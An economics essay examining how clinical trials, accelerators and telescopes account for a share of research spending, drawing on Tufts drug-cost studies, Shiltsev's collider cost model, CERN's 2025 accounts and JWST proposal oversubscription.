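A clinical trial is an experiment on people, and companies generally can't sell a new drug without one. Since the 1980s, computers and automated laboratories have made it much easier to find compounds worth testing, but regulators still want evidence from patients. If discovery and trials are complements, trials should have become a growing share of the cost of developing a drug.

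The share of a drug's cash development cost spent on clinical trials rose from about 42 per cent for drugs that companies first tested in people between 1970 and 1982 to about 70 per cent for those of 1983 to 1994. It then stayed flat, at 69 per cent, for the drugs of 1995 to 2007, even though companies developed these with far more of the new discovery technology. This timing doesn't fit the simple explanation that cheaper discovery shifted spending towards trials.

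### From a target to an approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists and biologists look for a compound that acts on it, then test the compound in cells and animals. DiMasi, Hansen and colleagues (1991), in *Cost of innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, describe the later steps. The company applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start testing in people 30 days later unless the agency objects. In Phase I, researchers look for a safe dose, usually in healthy volunteers. In Phase II, they give the drug to patients and get the first real evidence of whether it works. In Phase III, they test it in many more patients to confirm the benefit and catch rarer side effects.

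The figures below are in 2018 dollars and come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). A company often runs two or three trials in a phase, and the cost column covers all of them.

| Stage | Patients per trial | Months | Cost per candidate ($ million) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | none | 31 | 11.8 | 68% |
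| Phase I | 51 | 28 | 7.1 | 60% |
| Phase II | 235 | 34 | 21.0 | 36% |
| Phase III | 630 | 38 | 89.3 | 66% |
| FDA review | none | 16 | 2.6 | 88% |

Multiplying the last column gives 8.5 per cent, so about twelve candidates start laboratory and animal work for every drug that reaches the market.

The clinical share (spending on trials divided by spending on trials and preclinical work together) differs from the experimental share. Preclinical work includes experimental input such as assays, animals and bench chemistry, and trials include some cognitive input, such as choosing the dose and analysing the results. The two shares would be equal only if these amounts cancelled out. But companies report the clinical share, and the trial is the experiment they have found hardest to replace.

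### The clinical share in three surveys

Joseph DiMasi, an economist at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, led the 1991 study and two later ones that used nearly the same method, *The price of innovation* (DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski, 2003) and *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016). For each study, the researchers asked drug companies for confidential records on a random sample of compounds that the companies had developed themselves. They divided the average clinical cost of a compound by the proportion that won approval, so the cost per approved drug includes the cost of the failures.

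Companies cannot assign most preclinical spending to particular compounds. DiMasi and his co-authors therefore used the companies' yearly totals, matching clinical spending in one year with preclinical spending about five years earlier. They applied the ratio between the two to the clinical cost to estimate the preclinical cost.

All three studies report cash cost, which is the money companies paid out, and capitalised cost, which adds the return investors could have earned elsewhere while waiting for the drug to reach the market. At the 10.5 per cent rate in the 2016 study, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71, and a dollar spent three years before counts as $1.35. Capitalising therefore raises preclinical work's share of the total, because that work comes first. Cash cost is the better measure of how companies divide research spending, though a company planning a project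 has reason to count the wait as well.

| | 1991 study | 2003 study | 2016 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds in the sample | 93 | 68 | 106 |
| Companies | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| First tested in people | 1970–1982 | 1983–1994 | 1995–2007 |
| Compounds approved after entering trials | 23% | 21.5% | 11.8% |
| Preclinical cash cost per approved drug ($ million) | 65.5 | 121 | 430 |
| Clinical cash cost per approved drug ($ million) | 48.1 | 282 | 965 |
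| Clinical share of cash cost | 42% | 70% | 69% |
| Total capitalised cost ($ million) | 231 | 802 | 2,558 |
| Clinical share of capitalised cost | 33% | 58% | 57% |

The dollar amounts are in 1987, 2000 and 2013 prices respectively, which does not affect the shares. Ronald Hansen's similar 1979 study covered drugs first tested between 1963 and 1975. When DiMasi and colleagues converted his results to 1987 dollars, clinical work came to $39.2 million of a capitalised total of $100.5 million, or 39 per cent. The clinical share therefore fell slightly before its one large rise.

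The five-year lag affects the estimate, but it can't explain the rise. In the 1991 survey, preclinical work accounted for 66 per cent of the companies' total spending on their own new drugs over the whole period. Adjusting for the lag reduced this to 58 per cent, because spending was growing and each year's preclinical work belonged to a later, larger set of trials. Using a lag of four or six years would have changed the result by only a percentage point or two.

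A change in the companies surveyed is a more serious possibility. The first survey covered only American-owned companies, while the second included foreign ones. DiMasi and colleagues also noticed that reported spending on basic research varied widely between companies, which suggested that they did not all classify preclinical work the same way.

James Love, a critic of the industry's cost claims, argues in *The Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs* (2016) that the clinical trial costs are the only real data in the latest Tufts study, and that they come from an opaque, confidential sample. The Tufts centre also gets some of its funding from drug companies. These are reasonable objections to the well-known $2.6 billion total. They are weaker against the clinical share, because an inflated clinical cost would inflate the preclinical estimate in the same proportion. The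 split between the two depends on the companies' yearly totals, which are also confidential, and not on the sample of compounds.

### Other estimates of the split

Sertkaya and colleagues tried to avoid company surveys by estimating the cost of trials from databases of thousands of negotiated contracts. They multiplied the cost per patient by the number of patients and trials. An approved drug cost $172.7 million on average, or $515.8 million including failures, and $879.3 million including both failures and the cost of capital. Clinical trials before approval made up 68, 60.5 and 53 per cent of these totals, respectively.

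Including the cost of failed candidates lowers the clinical share because most candidates fail before the expensive trials. For each approved drug, the company pays for about twelve rounds of preclinical work but fewer than two phase III programmes. These totals also include FDA review and studies after approval, which the DiMasi figures leave out. If those two items are excluded and failures are still counted, the clinical share is 69 per cent.

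Sertkaya and colleagues' split between preclinical and clinical spending matches the 2016 DiMasi study almost exactly, but they had no direct data on preclinical costs and set them at 44.6 per cent of clinical costs, a ratio taken from that study. The match is therefore not independent confirmation. Their contract data do provide an independent check on what trials cost, and imply a much lower figure than the companies reported, but cannot be used to check how spending divides between trials and the laboratory.

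Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, reviewed the published estimates and found that clinical development made up 50 to 58 per cent of the total in the few studies that gave a breakdown. This is close to the capitalised figures above. Most of the difference between that range and the 70 per cent cash share of 2003 comes from counting the cost of waiting, so the lower range does not show that trials had become less important.

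In *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021), the Congressional Budget Office put the industry's research spending at $83 billion in 2019, about ten times the annual level of the 1980s after adjusting for inflation. It relied on published studies of the cost per drug, so the report doesn't add a separate measurement of the split.

The industry's trade association, PhRMA, publishes its members' spending by phase every year, but these figures do not measure the cost of an average drug. They compare this year's trials with this year's laboratory work, without adjusting for the five-year lag. They also include work on products already on the market, which took 16.5 per cent of spending on prescription drug research among the companies in the 2016 DiMasi survey. Another 10.2 per cent went on compounds that the companies had licensed or bought. When a company buys a compound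 that is ready for trials, someone else has already paid for the preclinical work, so more licensing would raise the clinical share of its yearly spending without any change in how anyone does research.

The evidence for a large rise comes mainly from one research group and two sets of companies. Errors of a few percentage points wouldn't remove the rise, but no independent series confirms it.

### Whether cheaper discovery came first

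In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues collected evidence of how much drug discovery had improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, chemists learned to make large families of compounds in parallel, which raised one chemist's yearly output perhaps 800-fold. From the mid-1990s, automated screening cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein about tenfold. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure came to take less than a thousandth of the labour it had needed fifty years earlier.

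Most of this came too late to explain the jump in the clinical share. The drugs in the 2003 study entered human testing between 1983 and 1994, typically about four years after chemists first made them, so many were made around 1980, before the new methods had spread. The drugs in the 2016 study entered testing from 1995 on, less than three years after synthesis on average. They should show the effect most clearly, but their clinical share didn't rise.

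Several of these advances also lowered the cost of experiments, not of thinking. A robot that tests 100,000 compounds is running 100,000 experiments. Researchers' pay was rising, so human thinking didn't get cheaper. The mixture of thought and laboratory testing that produces a candidate became cheap, so the split between preclinical and clinical work can show at most whether that mixture can replace trials.

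The 2003 study allows a rough estimate of σ for the first interval. DiMasi and colleagues found that the average cost of a clinical phase had risen about fivefold after inflation since the previous study, while the cost of long-term animal testing had risen only 60 per cent. If animal testing is a fair guide to preclinical prices, trials became about 3.1 times as expensive relative to preclinical work. The ratio of clinical to preclinical spending rose 3.2-fold, from 0.73 to 2.33. Together, these figures give a σ of about zero, meaning that companies hardly replaced trials with laboratory work.

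The same method gives a very different answer for the second interval. Payments to trial sites per patient rose about 4.5-fold between 1989 and 2011, while average American wages roughly doubled. The change in preclinical prices is unknown, but if trials became twice as expensive relative to preclinical work, σ is about 1.05, because the spending ratio barely changed. Any large rise in the relative price of trials, combined with a flat share, would also give a σ near one.

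The two results conflict partly because companies changed how much discovery they did. Between drugs approved in the 1980s and those approved in the 1990s, preclinical cash cost per approved drug rose by only 2.3 per cent a year after inflation, while clinical cost rose by 11.8 per cent. DiMasi and colleagues report that from then to the early 2010s, preclinical cost grew by 9.6 per cent a year and clinical cost by 9.2 per cent. Spending on discovery grew about as fast as spending on trials even though discovery tools were improving quickly. Companies did much more discovery as it became cheaper, which is what we would expect if σ were close to one. They also needed more candidates per approval, because the proportion of compounds that survived clinical testing had nearly halved.

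The price of a trial is hard to define because companies took more measurements from each patient during the 1990s. DiMasi and his co-authors cite data showing that procedures per patient rose by 27 per cent in phase III, 90 per cent in phase II and 120 per cent in phase I between 1990 and 1997. The price per trial rose sharply, but the price per procedure rose less because each trial included more procedures. With the smaller, per-procedure price rise, the first interval gives a negative σ, which is impossible, so something besides prices must have changed the share.

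### Why approvals per dollar fell

Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law (the steady improvement in computer chips). *The promises of quantitative systems pharmacology modelling for drug development* shows that the cost per new drug rose exponentially from 1980 until about 2008, after which approvals recovered.

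Complementarity alone can't produce such a fall. If discovery gets cheaper and trials don't change, a company can do what it did before for less money. Poor substitution between the two limits how much the company gains, but can't make it worse off. Something else must have made new drugs harder to develop, and it could also have raised the clinical share.

Regulation is an obvious possible explanation for rising drug development costs. A 1962 law required American companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug works, whereas before they only had to show that it was safe. The 1991 DiMasi study lists two older estimates of the cost of a successful drug, both excluding the cost of failures: about $0.5 million for drugs of the 1950s, and $2.5 million to $4.5 million for the late 1960s. DiMasi and his coauthors thought the new law plausibly explained part of the difference. Such a requirement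 raises spending on experiments whether or not thinking has become cheaper.

Regulation is a less convincing explanation for the jump of the 1980s. FDA review time fell from about 30 months for the drugs in the first survey to 18 in the second and 16 in the third. The FDA can decide faster and still require more evidence, and Scannell and colleagues argue that regulators become more cautious after every safety scandal but rarely relax after successes. But no comparable new legal standard appeared between the first two groups of drugs.

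Good existing drugs also make it harder for new ones to succeed. Scannell and colleagues call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because it would be hard for new songs to succeed if everyone could listen to the Beatles for free and never got tired of them. Once a good generic drug for blood pressure exists, a new one has to work better or help the patients the generic doesn't. The remaining improvement is often small, and detecting small improvements takes large trials.

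The arithmetic is harsh. For a trial comparing two groups, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

n = 16/d²

patients, where d is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation between patients. An effect of 0.5 needs 64 patients per group, or 128 in all. Half that effect needs 512. At the average phase III cost of $53,180 per patient in the 2024 Sertkaya study, the bill rises from $6.8 million to $27.2 million. The price per patient hasn't changed, but the price of answering the question has quadrupled. If researchers count answered questions, trials have become more expensive relative to thinking, and a rising clinical share is evidence of complements. If they count patients, the share has risen at constant prices and says nothing about σ.

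Scannell and colleagues also blame the companies. Managers tended to add people and projects in the hope of beating competitors, which pushes up spending at every stage. Many companies also relied too much on screening huge numbers of compounds against a single protein. A compound can bind well to a protein without helping the patient. If a laboratory test predicts trial results poorly, running the test a thousand times faster mostly produces more candidates that fail in people.

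The fall in the success rate is consistent with that last explanation, but also with a move towards harder diseases. DiMasi and colleagues estimate that the lower success rate alone would have raised the capitalised cost of a drug by 57 per cent between the 2003 and 2016 studies, and that higher cash costs for trials alone would have raised it by 83 per cent.

### Inside the trial budget

A large part of the money in a trial pays people to look after patients and paperwork. Sertkaya, Birkenbach and colleagues, in *Examination of Clinical Trial Costs and Barriers for Drug Development*, broke the budget down for the US health department, and Sertkaya (2016), in *Key cost drivers of pharmaceutical clinical trials in the United States*, published the results in a journal. The three largest identifiable costs were these, with ranges across the phases:

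- Clinical procedures, such as scans and biopsies, took 15 to 22 per cent.
- Administrative staff took 11 to 29 per cent.
- Site monitoring took 9 to 14 per cent. Monitors visit or contact hospitals to check that staff are following the protocol and that the trial data match the patients' records.

Nurses, doctors, laboratory tests, recruitment and overheads make up much of the remaining cost. So administration and monitoring can cost more than the medical procedures that produce the data. When trials take a larger share of a drug company's budget, a good part of the increase pays for labour.

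Materials and depreciation shrank as a share of the pharmaceutical industry's research costs after 2002, even though trials accounted for most of the cost of a new drug. This is partly because a company that runs its own trial records much of the cost as salaries, and because the industry's figures leave out trials that contractors run.

In the 2023 survey of American companies, NCSES put worldwide sales of phase I to III trial services at $31.0 billion, compared with $4.8 billion for all other medical research services. NCSES estimated more than half of the trial figure to fill in missing answers, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the gap suggests that drug companies contract out far more of their trials than of their other research.

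Whether clerical work in a trial counts as experimental input affects how much AI lowers the price of thinking relative to trials. There is a good reason to count it, since someone has to copy results into the database and chase missing forms before there are any data. But AI can do much of this work, so its price may fall along with the price of thinking. Suppose administration and monitoring make up 30 per cent of a trial's cost. If AI makes both that work and scientific thinking ten times cheaper, the trial becomes 27 per cent cheaper, and thinking becomes 7.3 times cheaper relative to trials rather than ten.

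Counting clerical trial work as cognitive input would instead lower the initial experimental share. If trials are 69 per cent of cash cost, moving 30 per cent of the trial budget to the cognitive side leaves 48 per cent. A company could honestly report either figure, but to follow the share over time, it would have to list clerical trial work separately and classify it the same way every year.

### How AI and new rules could move the share

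The best evidence on recruitment comes from a randomised experiment by Unlu and colleagues (2025), *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models*. It covered about 4,500 patients who might qualify for a heart failure trial at an American hospital group. Staff checked half of the records by hand and the other half after an AI system had read them. The trial enrolled 35 patients from the AI group and 19 from the manual group. Faster enrolment shortens a trial and saves staff time, but the trial still needs as many patients. These savings make experiments cheaper, which lowers their share of research costs if thinking and experiments are complements.

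AI can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. If a model predicts each patient's outcome from information collected before treatment, statisticians can subtract the predictable part of the variation between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real outcomes, the required number of patients falls by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by a quarter, and 0.7 by about half. Here thinking directly replaces experiments, so it would lower experiments' share of research costs. This method works best where doctors already have good records of how the disease develops.

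Evidence on drugs that AI helped to discover is still limited. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of such compounds had passed phase I, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent had passed, close to the historical average, though the sample was very small. So far, AI seems better at designing compounds that are safe and behave well in the body than at choosing the right biological targets.

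Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, shows how much testing remains after a quick discovery. AI helped to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported a phase II trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on placebo. But the trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups, and its main purpose was to test safety. The drug's developer still needs larger and longer trials to find out whether the benefit is real.

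Rule changes push the clinical share of drug development costs in different directions. In January 2025, international regulators adopted a new version of their guideline on good clinical practice (ICH E6(R3)), which encourages companies to focus monitoring on the risks that matter. That should make trials cheaper. In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some other drugs, using computer models and lab-grown human tissue instead. Less animal testing would make preclinical work cheaper and so raise the clinical share. But animal tests are also experiments, so replacing them with computer models would lower the experimental share.

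The table roughly compares these effects, using the stage costs and success rates in the 2024 Sertkaya study. It covers cash spending up to the end of phase III, including spending on failures. Each row changes one thing and assumes that companies otherwise carry on as before.

| Change | Cost per approved drug ($ million) | Clinical share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 451 | 69% |
| Preclinical work costs half as much per candidate | 382 | 82% |
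| Phase I success rises from 60 to 85 per cent | 394 | 75% |
| Phase II success rises from 36 to 50 per cent | 367 | 73% |
| Phase III success rises from 66 to 80 per cent | 369 | 69% |
| Trials cost 15 per cent less because AI halves administration and monitoring | 404 | 66% |
| Regulators accept two phase III trials instead of three | 400 | 65% |

Better drugs save money on trials, but they raise the clinical share of costs or leave it unchanged. If more compounds pass phase II, a company needs fewer candidates for each approval. It then spends less per approval on preclinical work, phase I and phase II but the same amount on phase III, so the clinical share rises. If more compounds pass phase III, spending per approval falls by the same proportion at every stage, so the share stays the same.

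The result depends on how the company improves its odds. Suppose phase II success rises to 50 per cent because the company uses AI to study its candidates more closely and sends only half as many on to tests in people. Only 34 per cent of candidates would pass preclinical work, and preclinical spending per approved drug would rise from $139 million to $199 million. Clinical spending would fall from $312 million to $268 million, and the clinical share would drop to 57 per cent. At today's preclinical costs the total would rise slightly, to $467 million, so the company would gain only if AI also made each candidate cheaper. If AI halved the preclinical cost of each candidate, the total would fall to $367 million and the clinical share would rise to 73 per cent.

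## Particle accelerators and telescopes

Drug trials have become more expensive partly because companies need more patients to answer each question. Physicists and astronomers similarly need a better accelerator or telescope once they have learned what the current one can show them, and the better one usually costs more. This could raise the experimental share of their budgets even if the price of thinking stayed the same.

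In 2025, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, spent about twice as much on people as on equipment, supplies and energy combined. But many of those people build and run its machines, so experiments account for a much larger share of its spending than the non-staff costs alone. In astronomy, observing time has no price, so a shortage of it lengthens the queue for telescopes without raising recorded spending.

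### Price and Rescher on the rising cost of discovery

The physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price made the classic case that science keeps getting more expensive. In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* (republished by Columbia University Press in 1986 as *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*), he estimated that science had grown 100,000-fold in three centuries. He argued that it could not grow another hundredfold, because there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History).

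Price thought money would run out sooner than people. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he found that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research grows as the square of that total. To get three times as many good scientists, a country would therefore need nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. If it already spent 2.5 per cent of its national output on research, it would then have to spend about twice its entire output.

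Under Price's second rule, the cost per scientist rises in proportion to the number of scientists. The rule doesn't divide this increase between instruments and salaries, so we can't use it to work out the experimental share.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher offered a reason for the rising cost in *Scientific Progress* (1978). Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, later set out the argument, which has roughly these steps:

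1. Human senses evolved to work under everyday conditions. Early scientists could learn a great deal close to this "home base", with little equipment.
2. Each generation of instruments gives access to a limited range of temperatures, energies, distances or other conditions. After researchers have made the major discoveries in that range, further work with the same instruments yields little.
3. New phenomena do not run out further from home, so there is always more to discover.
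4. To reach them, researchers need the next generation of instruments, which is typically about ten times better in some respect, such as energy, sensitivity or precision.
5. Each step is harder than the one before, especially close to physical limits such as absolute zero or the speed of light.
6. Major discoveries therefore become more and more expensive. Rescher compares this to an arms race against nature.

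In the 1978 book, Rescher argued that science had made steady progress only because its resources had grown exponentially. If the number of major discoveries grows with the logarithm of total effort to date, each doubling of that effort brings the same number of discoveries. If a field with a constant budget took the last ten years to double its total effort, the next doubling will take twenty years and the one after that forty. Rescher (1982), in *Moral issues relating to the economics of new knowledge*, concluded that even a large increase in funding may not bring a corresponding increase in results.

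According to this argument, thinking cannot make up for old data, which means that σ is low, and a useful experiment keeps getting more expensive, which raises its price relative to thinking. Together, these two claims predict a rising experimental share even if thinking does not get cheaper.

### What accelerators cost

A particle collider speeds up two beams of particles and smashes them together. Higher collision energy, measured in teraelectronvolts (TeV), lets physicists produce heavier particles.

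Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, put the costs of 17 large accelerators on a common basis in 2014 dollars. The table below gives his estimates for four machines that can collide protons. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) is in New York State, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is CERN's 27-kilometre ring. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas in 1993. The Future Circular Collider (FCC) is a proposed successor to the LHC, shown here in a version with a 100-kilometre tunnel. The cost per TeV uses the midpoint of each cost range, and the last column compares that midpoint with Shiltsev's estimate of world spending on particle physics, about $3 billion a year.

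| Collider | Energy (TeV) | Cost ($ billion) | Cost per TeV ($ billion) | Years of world spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC | 0.5 | 0.8–1.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| LHC | 14 | 7–11 | 0.64 | 3 |
| Super Collider (cancelled) | 40 | 19–25 | 0.55 | 7 |
| FCC, proton version (proposed) | 100 | 21–39 | 0.30 | 10 |

Each step up in accelerator energy costs more in total but less per TeV. The LHC cost about nine times as much as RHIC and reaches 28 times the energy. Both machines reused existing tunnels and equipment, so building them from scratch would have cost more.

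Shiltsev found that a simple formula matches the full cost of most of these machines to within about 30 per cent. For a collider with superconducting magnets, the cost in billions of 2014 dollars is

2√(L/10) + 2√E + 2√(P/100)

where L is the total length of tunnel in kilometres, E is the energy in TeV and P is the site's electrical power in megawatts. For the FCC, with 100 TeV, 100 kilometres of tunnel and 400 megawatts, the three terms are 6.3, 20 and 4, for a total of $30.3 billion. The square roots mean that a machine four times as large in every respect costs twice as much. On new sites, RHIC would have cost about $3.9 billion and the LHC about $12 billion by this formula, only a threefold difference.

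Rescher was therefore right that each new generation of accelerators costs more, and the price of a frontier machine has risen much faster than a physicist's pay. But builders have also made each unit of energy much cheaper to produce. Whether experiments have become more or less expensive relative to physicists' pay thus depends on what counts as one experiment. The same is true of computing in AI companies.

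A collider's precision matters as well as its energy. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), European particle physicists have recommended a version of the FCC that collides electrons with positrons as the laboratory's next flagship. Shiltsev estimated that a similar machine would cost about $10.4 billion and reach 0.24 TeV, less than a fiftieth of the LHC's energy. Physicists want an electron-positron collider because these particles, unlike protons, have no known internal parts, so their collisions are much easier to measure precisely.

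The price of a machine also includes the cost of a lot of thinking. European laboratories often quote only the main industrial contracts and the labour directly connected with them. American government accounts add research, engineering design, management, overheads, inflation and a reserve for unexpected costs, which makes the total 2.0 to 2.5 times as large. The European figure therefore omits half or more of the full cost, though only part of what it omits is cognitive work. If AI makes design and management cheaper, it will make the accelerator cheaper too, just as cheaper clerical work would make drug trials cheaper.

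Early cost estimates can be badly wrong. A column in Science Musings (1986) put the Super Collider at $5 billion, but by 1993 the estimate had reached $11.8 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Comparing a planned machine's estimated cost with a finished machine's actual cost may therefore understate how fast costs are rising.

Funders can also keep construction spending from rising, whatever physicists need. *Report of the Snowmass 2021 Collider Implementation Task Force (2022)* notes that a project like the LHC costs several years of the whole field's funding. Shiltsev assumes that governments will spend at most a third of the world's particle physics budget on the next big collider over about ten years, or $10 billion. At that rate, the proton version of the FCC would take thirty years to pay for. Under such a rule, physicists who need a larger machine wait longer for it, and construction's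 share of the budget never exceeds a third.

### Where CERN's money goes

CERN spent 1,398 million Swiss francs in 2025. Its accounts divide this into 651 million for personnel (46.5 per cent) and 748 million for materials (53.5 per cent), which include 92 million for electricity, heating and water.

But the "materials" heading is misleading because it includes some spending on people. CERN has recorded fellows and graduates there since 2023, and in 2025 they cost 117 million francs. The heading also includes payments to visiting "associated members of the personnel". The table below counts both groups under people instead.

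| | Million francs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 650.7 | 46.5% |
| Fellows, graduates and associates | 153.3 | 11.0% |
| Goods, consumables and supplies | 292.3 | 20.9% |
| Energy, water, helium and nitrogen | 94.8 | 6.8% |
| Service contracts and temporary labour | 124.2 | 8.9% |
| Consultants, other overheads and financial costs | 83.2 | 5.9% |
| **Total** | 1,398.4 | 100% |

People account for 57.5 per cent of CERN's spending, and equipment, supplies and energy for 27.7 per cent. The 27.7 per cent is about twice the equipment and materials share in American companies, although the categories differ. Reclassifying fellows and graduates changes the materials share by 8 percentage points, so anyone comparing CERN's accounts from before and after 2023 could mistake the new classification for a shift towards experiments.

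Delays also affect the share, even when the physics and the price of thinking stay the same. CERN planned to spend 380 million francs on goods in its revised 2025 budget but spent only 292 million, largely because parts of several projects slipped to later years. As a result, goods made up 20.9 per cent of actual spending, compared with 25.6 per cent of the planned budget.

The accounts leave out the salaries of most of the physicists who use the data, because universities and national institutes pay them. These institutions also pay for much of the detectors and computing. The accounts also omit the original construction of the LHC, because CERN paid for it years ago. To see roughly how much these omissions matter, suppose 10,000 visiting physicists each spend half their time on CERN's experiments, and a year of a physicist's time costs 100,000 francs. Suppose also that the 6.5 billion francs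 Shiltsev gives for the LHC is spread over 25 years of use.

| Million francs a year | CERN alone | With visiting physicists | With LHC construction as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 804 | 1,304 | 1,304 |
| Equipment, supplies and energy | 387 | 387 | 647 |
| Services, overheads and finance | 207 | 207 | 207 |
| **Total** | 1,398 | 1,898 | 2,158 |
| Equipment, supplies and energy, share | 28% | 20% | 30% |

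Most of the money goes to people in all three columns. The last column puts the machine share on the high side because it counts both the LHC and its current upgrade, which cost CERN another 120 million francs in 2025. But it omits what outside institutes spend on detectors and computing. Adding 300 million francs a year for these would raise the machine share in that column to 39 per cent.

Most of CERN's staff help to produce data, so their pay is at least partly spending on experiments rather than thinking. Of the 2,681 full-time equivalent staff in 2025, about 796 worked on the accelerators, 962 on infrastructure and services, and 468 on projects such as the upgrade and studies of future colliders. The other 455 worked on experiments and research, but only 22 of these were in the theory group.

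The experimental share is 76 per cent if everything in the last column except the visiting physicists and the theory group counts as experimental, and 30 per cent if only equipment, supplies and energy count. The true share is somewhere in between, since engineers design as well as build, and visiting physicists sometimes run detectors. A laboratory could narrow this range only by recording how its people spend their time, not by getting more detailed price data.

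### More physics from the same collisions

Rescher's claim that old instruments stop yielding major results is hard to test, but CERN's recent work shows that thinking can replace some experiments. The LHC produces far more collisions than anyone can store, so each detector has a trigger, a system that quickly selects which ones to keep. The LHCb experiment now does this entirely in software. According to CERN, the new trigger is at least twice as efficient as the old one for some decays of particles containing charm or beauty quarks, so physicists can collect as many of these decays in one year as they used to in two.

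Cognitive input also makes existing experiments more useful by letting physicists keep finding new results in old data. In 2025, the ATLAS experiment published further results that it obtained by applying machine learning and a better understanding of its detector to collisions recorded during the LHC's previous run.

But the replacement is only partial. Random error usually falls with the square root of the number of events, so a trigger that doubles the number makes a measurement only about 1.4 times as precise. ATLAS had to combine its old data with collisions from 2022 to 2024 to find evidence of the Higgs boson's extremely rare decay into two muons. Analyzing existing collisions also cannot produce a particle too heavy for the LHC to make. σ is probably higher for improving a measurement than for reaching a new energy, and CERN's total budget covers both.

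### The cost of space telescopes

Equipment takes a larger share of the cost of space astronomy. The 1986 column describes the Hubble Space Telescope as a $1.5 billion project. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, including its first five years of operation. Over twenty years, that is $500 million a year, or more than $60,000 per observing hour at the current 8,000 hours a year.

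*JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) lists 2,333 investigators in the latest observing programme. Even if each spent half a year on it, their time would cost $175 million, at $75,000 each, and the telescope would still account for 74 per cent of the total. Later operating costs would raise that share. As with an accelerator, much of the telescope's price went to engineers who designed and tested it.

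Budget cuts can also raise the experimental share. When NASA (2025) invited proposals for Hubble's next year of observations, it warned that research funding would be lower than in the past. The telescope still has to run, so astronomers' grants are easier to cut. The telescope's share of spending then rises because there is less money for thinking, even though thinking hasn't become cheaper.

### Observing time without a price

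Time on Webb and Hubble is free to astronomers. They write proposals, and committees of other astronomers choose the best. When more people want to observe, the price stays at zero and more proposals are rejected. Oversubscription, the time requested divided by the time available, measures this shortage.

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) runs the selection for both telescopes. Webb received 1,173 proposals for its first yearly cycle, according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*. For later cycles, the table's Webb figures come from Tomorrow's World Today and STScI's *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025), and its Hubble figures come from STScI (2026).

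| Telescope and cycle | Proposals | Time requested | Oversubscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, Cycle 2 | 1,602 | over 35,000 hours | 7 |
| Webb, Cycle 4 | 2,377 | about 78,000 hours | 9 |
| Webb, Cycle 5 | 2,935 | 101,751 hours | 13 |
| Hubble, Cycle 34 | 884 | 20,487 orbits | 7.5 |

Requests for time on Webb nearly tripled between Cycles 2 and 5, while the time on offer rose from 5,000 to 8,000 hours. That can't rise much further, because a year has only 8,760 hours. STScI is offering slightly less for Cycle 6, up to 7,700 hours, according to its *JWST New Features and Updates*. If astronomers ask for as much time as they did in Cycle 5, the reduction will raise oversubscription from 12.7 to 13.2.

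### What a longer queue can show

The queue for telescope time can provide information that spending records lack. Suppose AI lets astronomers do twice as much thinking per hour of observation, while the number of observing hours stays fixed. Under the CES formula, the value of one more telescope hour, measured in hours of thought, rises by a factor of 2^(1/σ), which is 4 if σ is 0.5 and about 1.4 if σ is 2.

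If astronomers had to pay what observing time was worth, their spending on the telescope relative to thinking would double in the first case (four times the price, divided by twice the thinking) and fall by about 30 per cent in the second. They pay nothing, so the recorded telescope bill is the same in both cases. The budget share may therefore stay the same even as observing time becomes much more valuable. The shortage shows up as more and better proposals competing for the same hours.

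However, a longer queue doesn't prove that σ is below 1. In the example, an extra hour of observation becomes more valuable even when σ is 2, so astronomers would want more time in that case too. The inputs are complements only if the value of telescope time rises by a larger factor than the amount of thinking done per hour. Oversubscription measures how many hours people request and doesn't directly measure what those hours are worth.

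The quality of the rejected proposals would be better evidence. If committees turn down proposals that they would easily have accepted a few years earlier, an extra hour of observation has become more valuable. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz report that Webb had no time in Cycle 5 for many excellent proposals that reviewers liked. This suggests a real shortage, but without comparable scores from earlier cycles we can't tell how fast it is growing.

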